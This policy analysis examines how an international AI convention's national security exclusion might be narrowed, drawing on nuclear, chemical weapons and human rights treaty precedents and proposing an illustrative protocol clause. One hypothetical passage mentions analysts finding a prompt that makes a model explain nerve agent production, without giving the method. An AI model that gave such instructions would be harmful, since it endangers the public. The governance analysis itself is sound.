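Some kinds of strict treaties attract fewer members. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, compared more than 200 global environmental treaties. Treaties with precise obligations won fewer ratifications, as the researchers expected. Monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected them to deter governments too. Offers of financial or technical help attracted substantially more members, and procedures for settling disputes also raised the number.

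Governments have likewise been less likely to ratify the more demanding of the ten core UN human rights treaties. Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky argue in *Reserving Rights* (2020) that demanding provisions also make governments more likely to enter reservations. The AI convention bars almost all reservations, so a government that objected to oversight of its spies could not join and opt out of that duty alone. The national security exclusion partly makes up for this limit on reservations.

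These findings suggest that a limitation clause would have deterred fewer governments from joining the AI convention than a fixed list of tests, because a requirement of necessity is general and leaves governments room to judge. But Bernauer and colleagues could study only treaties that governments had finished negotiating, and talks on the hardest subjects may never produce a treaty. A government may also accept an inspector at a waste dump more readily than one at its intelligence headquarters.

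It is uncertain how many members the treaty gained by excluding national security. The exclusion helped keep the EU in, since the European Commission had no mandate to include national security. US officials had argued against the exclusion, so it was not a concession to them. The United States did win latitude over private companies, but it may still not ratify. The Global Governance Institute found it hard to imagine the US Senate ratifying any major new human rights treaty, and Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under Trump. Little public evidence shows whether governments such as Britain's and Canada's would have refused a treaty that covered their security services.

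### Nuclear safety and nuclear waste

Secret nuclear work can endanger people who have no say in it. In autumn 1957 a waste tank exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant, and less than two weeks later a British reactor that made plutonium for bombs caught fire. The Soviet authorities hid their accident for decades.

The main safety treaties still leave out most military sites. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 covers only civil power stations on land. The Joint Convention of 1997, on spent fuel and radioactive waste, has a rule for material that moves between the two worlds, as the IAEA's *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management* explains:

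1. The treaty covers spent fuel from civilian reactors and waste from civilian uses.
2. It also covers military material once a government has transferred it permanently to an exclusively civilian programme.
3. A government may bring in other military material by declaring it.
4. Each party reports on how it manages the material it has brought under the treaty, and the other parties review the report.

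The treaty excludes everything else in a military programme, but its preamble states that this material "should be managed in accordance with" the treaty's objectives (FCDO 2012). This creates no duty, though critics can cite it as a standard. The AI convention has no such statement about the safety of military AI.

A transfer rule would work less well for AI than for waste. A drum of waste leaves the military site when a civilian agency takes it over, but a defence ministry that releases a model keeps its own copy.

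Peer review has limits even for civilian sites. Japan took part in reviews under the Convention on Nuclear Safety for years before the 2011 Fukushima accident, yet the plant still lacked adequate protection against a tsunami.

Another nuclear treaty covers more military activity. In 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl disaster until Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. Later that year governments agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including those on warships. If an accident may spread significant radiation across a border, the state responsible must immediately tell the countries at risk what happened and what it expects next. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

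An AI treaty could copy this duty. A defence ministry that lost control of a model would have to tell other governments what the model could do and how to recognise it, but not why the ministry had built it.

### Nuclear inspections in the United States

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. After the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the agency sought wider access, and in 1997 it approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. By the end of 2018, 133 of the 181 countries with inspection agreements had brought such a protocol into force, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*.

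The American version took effect in January 2009. The NRC's *Additional Protocol: Frequently Asked Questions* describes it as nearly identical to the model for countries without nuclear weapons, except for a national security exclusion. The exclusion applies only where inspectors would gain access to "activities with direct national security significance" or to related places and information. Several American rules put it into practice:

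1. A defence contractor tells the Pentagon official in charge of its programme that it has something to report under the protocol.
2. The official must either assess whether and how inspectors could enter, or justify the exclusion of that location in writing, under the Pentagon's procurement rules (DFARS's *U.S.-International Atomic Energy Agency Additional Protocol*).
3. Before the president declares a site to the IAEA, every agency with a security interest in it must examine it. The president must send Congress the list of sites, with reasons, at least 60 days in advance.
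4. If the IAEA visits a declared site, American officials help the operator to protect classified and commercial information. They accompany the inspectors at all times.
5. The IAEA must protect confidential information and give the government its conclusions, according to the NNSA's *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021), a summary by the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons programme.

The third and fourth steps come partly from the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, which also forbids officials to declare to the IAEA any defence or energy department site that has direct national security significance. The IAEA cannot overrule them, so the weapons sites stay closed.

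The American exclusion is still tighter than Article 3(2) of the AI convention. It requires a direct link to national security, officials have to give reasons for closing a contractor's site to inspectors, and Congress can see which sites the president has added to the list or removed. The protocol also allows managed access, which lets inspectors enter a site while the government shields its secrets, so officials can protect one room without closing the whole building.

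The American experience is little evidence of how well inspectors can find a hidden programme, because the United States already has nuclear weapons and, as the U.S. Code records, joined the protocol voluntarily. Countries without nuclear weapons are a better test. Well over a hundred of them have accepted a protocol based on the model, which provides for managed access but has no national security exclusion. But they had already promised not to build nuclear weapons, so they had fewer secrets to protect.

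### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The boldest tool in the Chemical Weapons Convention is the challenge inspection, which can take place at a military base:

1. A party that suspects another of cheating names a site anywhere on the other's territory.
2. The treaty's executive council, on which 41 governments sit, has 12 hours to stop an abusive request. This takes a three-quarters majority.
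3. The suspected state cannot refuse the inspection, and must let the team into the site within 108 hours of its arrival in the country.
4. The two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see. The state may remove papers, cover equipment and switch off computers. It may also limit chemical analysis to whether banned substances are present.
5. If the state keeps something hidden, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way.
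6. The inspectors report what they found, and the council considers whether the state has broken the treaty.

No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. Britain did not request one in Russia after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury. A guilty state could use the 108 hours to clean up, and an inspection that found nothing would help clear its name. Supporters can argue that the threat of inspection deters cheating, but with no known requests, they have little evidence for this.

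Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention have a much better record. Governments declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors verified their destruction, much of it at military sites. The United States destroyed the last of these weapons in July 2023. The treaty has 193 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. This is the best evidence that a treaty can put inspectors on military sites and still attract nearly every country.

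The Chemical Weapons Convention does not prove that a similar treaty would work for AI. Most of the governments that joined it had already decided they could do without chemical weapons, but they want more AI. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later blamed its air force for further chemical attacks. The United States also added its own exception, a law that lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

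Managed access works for chemicals partly because inspectors can answer a narrow question by testing a sample. Similarly, a tester could bring a sealed set of questions about pathogens to a ministry, run them through the model on the ministry's computers, and report only whether the model exceeded an agreed danger level. But the ministry could present a harmless model and keep the dangerous one elsewhere. A national overseer who worked on the site all year would have a better chance of noticing the substitution than a foreign visitor.

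### Ways to change the AI convention

Four routes are open to governments that want the AI convention's rules to cover security work.

| Route | Who must agree | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| A state's own choice | That state | Depends on its own law |
| Interpretation by the Conference of the Parties | The parties meeting there | Not binding |
| Amendment | The Committee of Ministers and every party | Binds all parties |
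| Supplementary protocol | The states that negotiate and ratify it | Binds those states |

A government could act alone, without waiting for the convention to enter into force. It could apply the convention's rules to its intelligence agencies and pass a national law with the same rules for its armed forces. If it put this in a formal declaration, Article 36 of the convention would require the Secretary General of the Council of Europe to pass the declaration on to the other states. But the next government could reverse the decision.

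The Conference of the Parties could recommend a narrow reading of "related to" in the national security exclusion. It also decides the format of national reports, so it could invite each government to state whether it had used the exclusion. But it cannot bring national defence into the convention through interpretation, because Article 3(4) plainly excludes it.

An amendment could delete both exclusions, but any single party could block it by not accepting it. The EU would find it particularly difficult to accept, because its member states have kept responsibility for national security themselves. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report says the amendment procedure is mainly for minor procedural and technical changes, and that larger changes could be made through amending protocols.

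A supplementary protocol avoids the veto, because willing states can adopt stricter rules among themselves. The European Convention on Human Rights was extended this way. A 1983 protocol abolished the death penalty except in wartime. A 2002 protocol removed that exception, and nearly every member state has since ratified it. Ratification took time, but governments that were ready did not have to wait for the rest.

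A protocol on security uses would face a further obstacle in the EU, because such protocols are normally open only to parties to the main treaty. France and Germany would probably have to join the AI convention first. The findings of Bernauer and colleagues suggest that offering technical help could attract members. A small country might join so that its defence ministry could use a secure laboratory to test models it lacked the experts to test alone.

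### An illustrative clause

A protocol could include wording like this:

> 1. Chapters II to VI of the Convention apply to activities that protect national security or national defence, including research and development.
> 2. A Party may restrict a duty in those chapters only by law, and only as far and for as long as is necessary and proportionate to protect a specific security interest. A Party shall always assess, test and secure any system capable of causing mass death, and shall warn other Parties at once if it loses control of one.
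> 3. An independent body with security clearance shall have access to every such activity and to the reasons for each restriction. The body may suspend an activity until the Party corrects a serious failure.
> 4. Each Party shall report every year how many restrictions are in force. It shall publish the reasons for each restriction within ten years, unless the body finds that publication would still cause serious harm.

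The necessity condition resembles the one the Parliamentary Assembly proposed in 2024. The second sentence of paragraph 2 goes further, because a government could otherwise argue that secrecy made testing impossible. The ten-year period is arbitrary but short enough that many of the officials responsible could still answer for their decisions.

Governments would object most to the body's power to suspend AI systems. A defence minister whose country was under attack would not want the body to switch off a system that was shooting down missiles. Negotiators could let a minister override the body for a few days at a time, as long as the minister signed the order and the body kept a copy.

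Some intelligence agencies already work under binding outside oversight. Since 2018 an independent Dutch commission has been able to block certain surveillance operations that a minister has approved. The agencies complained that the checks slowed their work against foreign hackers, and in 2024 a temporary law replaced some of the advance approvals with supervision during the operation. The Dutch experience suggests that binding oversight of secret work is possible, but that governments will adjust it when it hinders that work.

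### What would the clause change?

Suppose an intelligence agency licenses a commercial model and adapts it to search intercepted messages. Article 3(2) lets its government exempt this use from the AI convention. Under a clause covering security uses, the agency would have to assess the adapted model's risks, test it where appropriate and keep records that the overseers could read. It could still decline to tell a suspected spy that the model had searched his messages, because a warning would ruin the investigation.

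If the agency's analysts found a prompt that made the model explain how to produce a nerve agent, the overseers could see the finding. They could press the agency to warn the developer through an employee with security clearance, and could suspend the agency's use of the model if it refused. The developer could then fix the public version without learning what the agency had been working on.

The clause would make a bigger difference to a model trained on a defence ministry's order, which the AI convention now excludes at every stage from planning to retirement. If a company were training such a model to predict biological attacks, the ministry would have to assess the danger before training began, and the overseers could visit the data centre. If they found that 300 people could copy the model, they could suspend the work until the ministry cut the number to 20.

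The public would learn very little at first. The ministry's yearly count of restrictions might rise from 11 to 12, without revealing that the twelfth concerned biology. But if somebody stole the model, other parties to the treaty would receive a warning within hours and could tell their laboratories which suspicious orders to look for.

### What would it still miss?

The overseers could inspect only the programmes they knew about. Officials willing to break the law could hide a model from them, much as the Swedish government misled the Strasbourg court about Torsten Leander's file. Legal protection for employees who report hidden programmes would help, and a real protocol should include it.

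Overseers can also be too trusting or too few. A small country might have to choose between experts with ties to the programme and independent overseers who could not understand the tests.

The clause would not reassure rival states about each other's models either. A secret report by a British committee would not convince Russia that a British cyber model was safe, and Britain would learn nothing about Russia's. Governments that wanted such assurance would need international inspectors, who would have to see enough to judge a model's safety without learning the secrets of every country they visited.

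The clause would bring research and development into the treaty only for security work. If a company trained the same pathogen model for its own purposes, the AI convention's research exclusion would still apply until the model was released.
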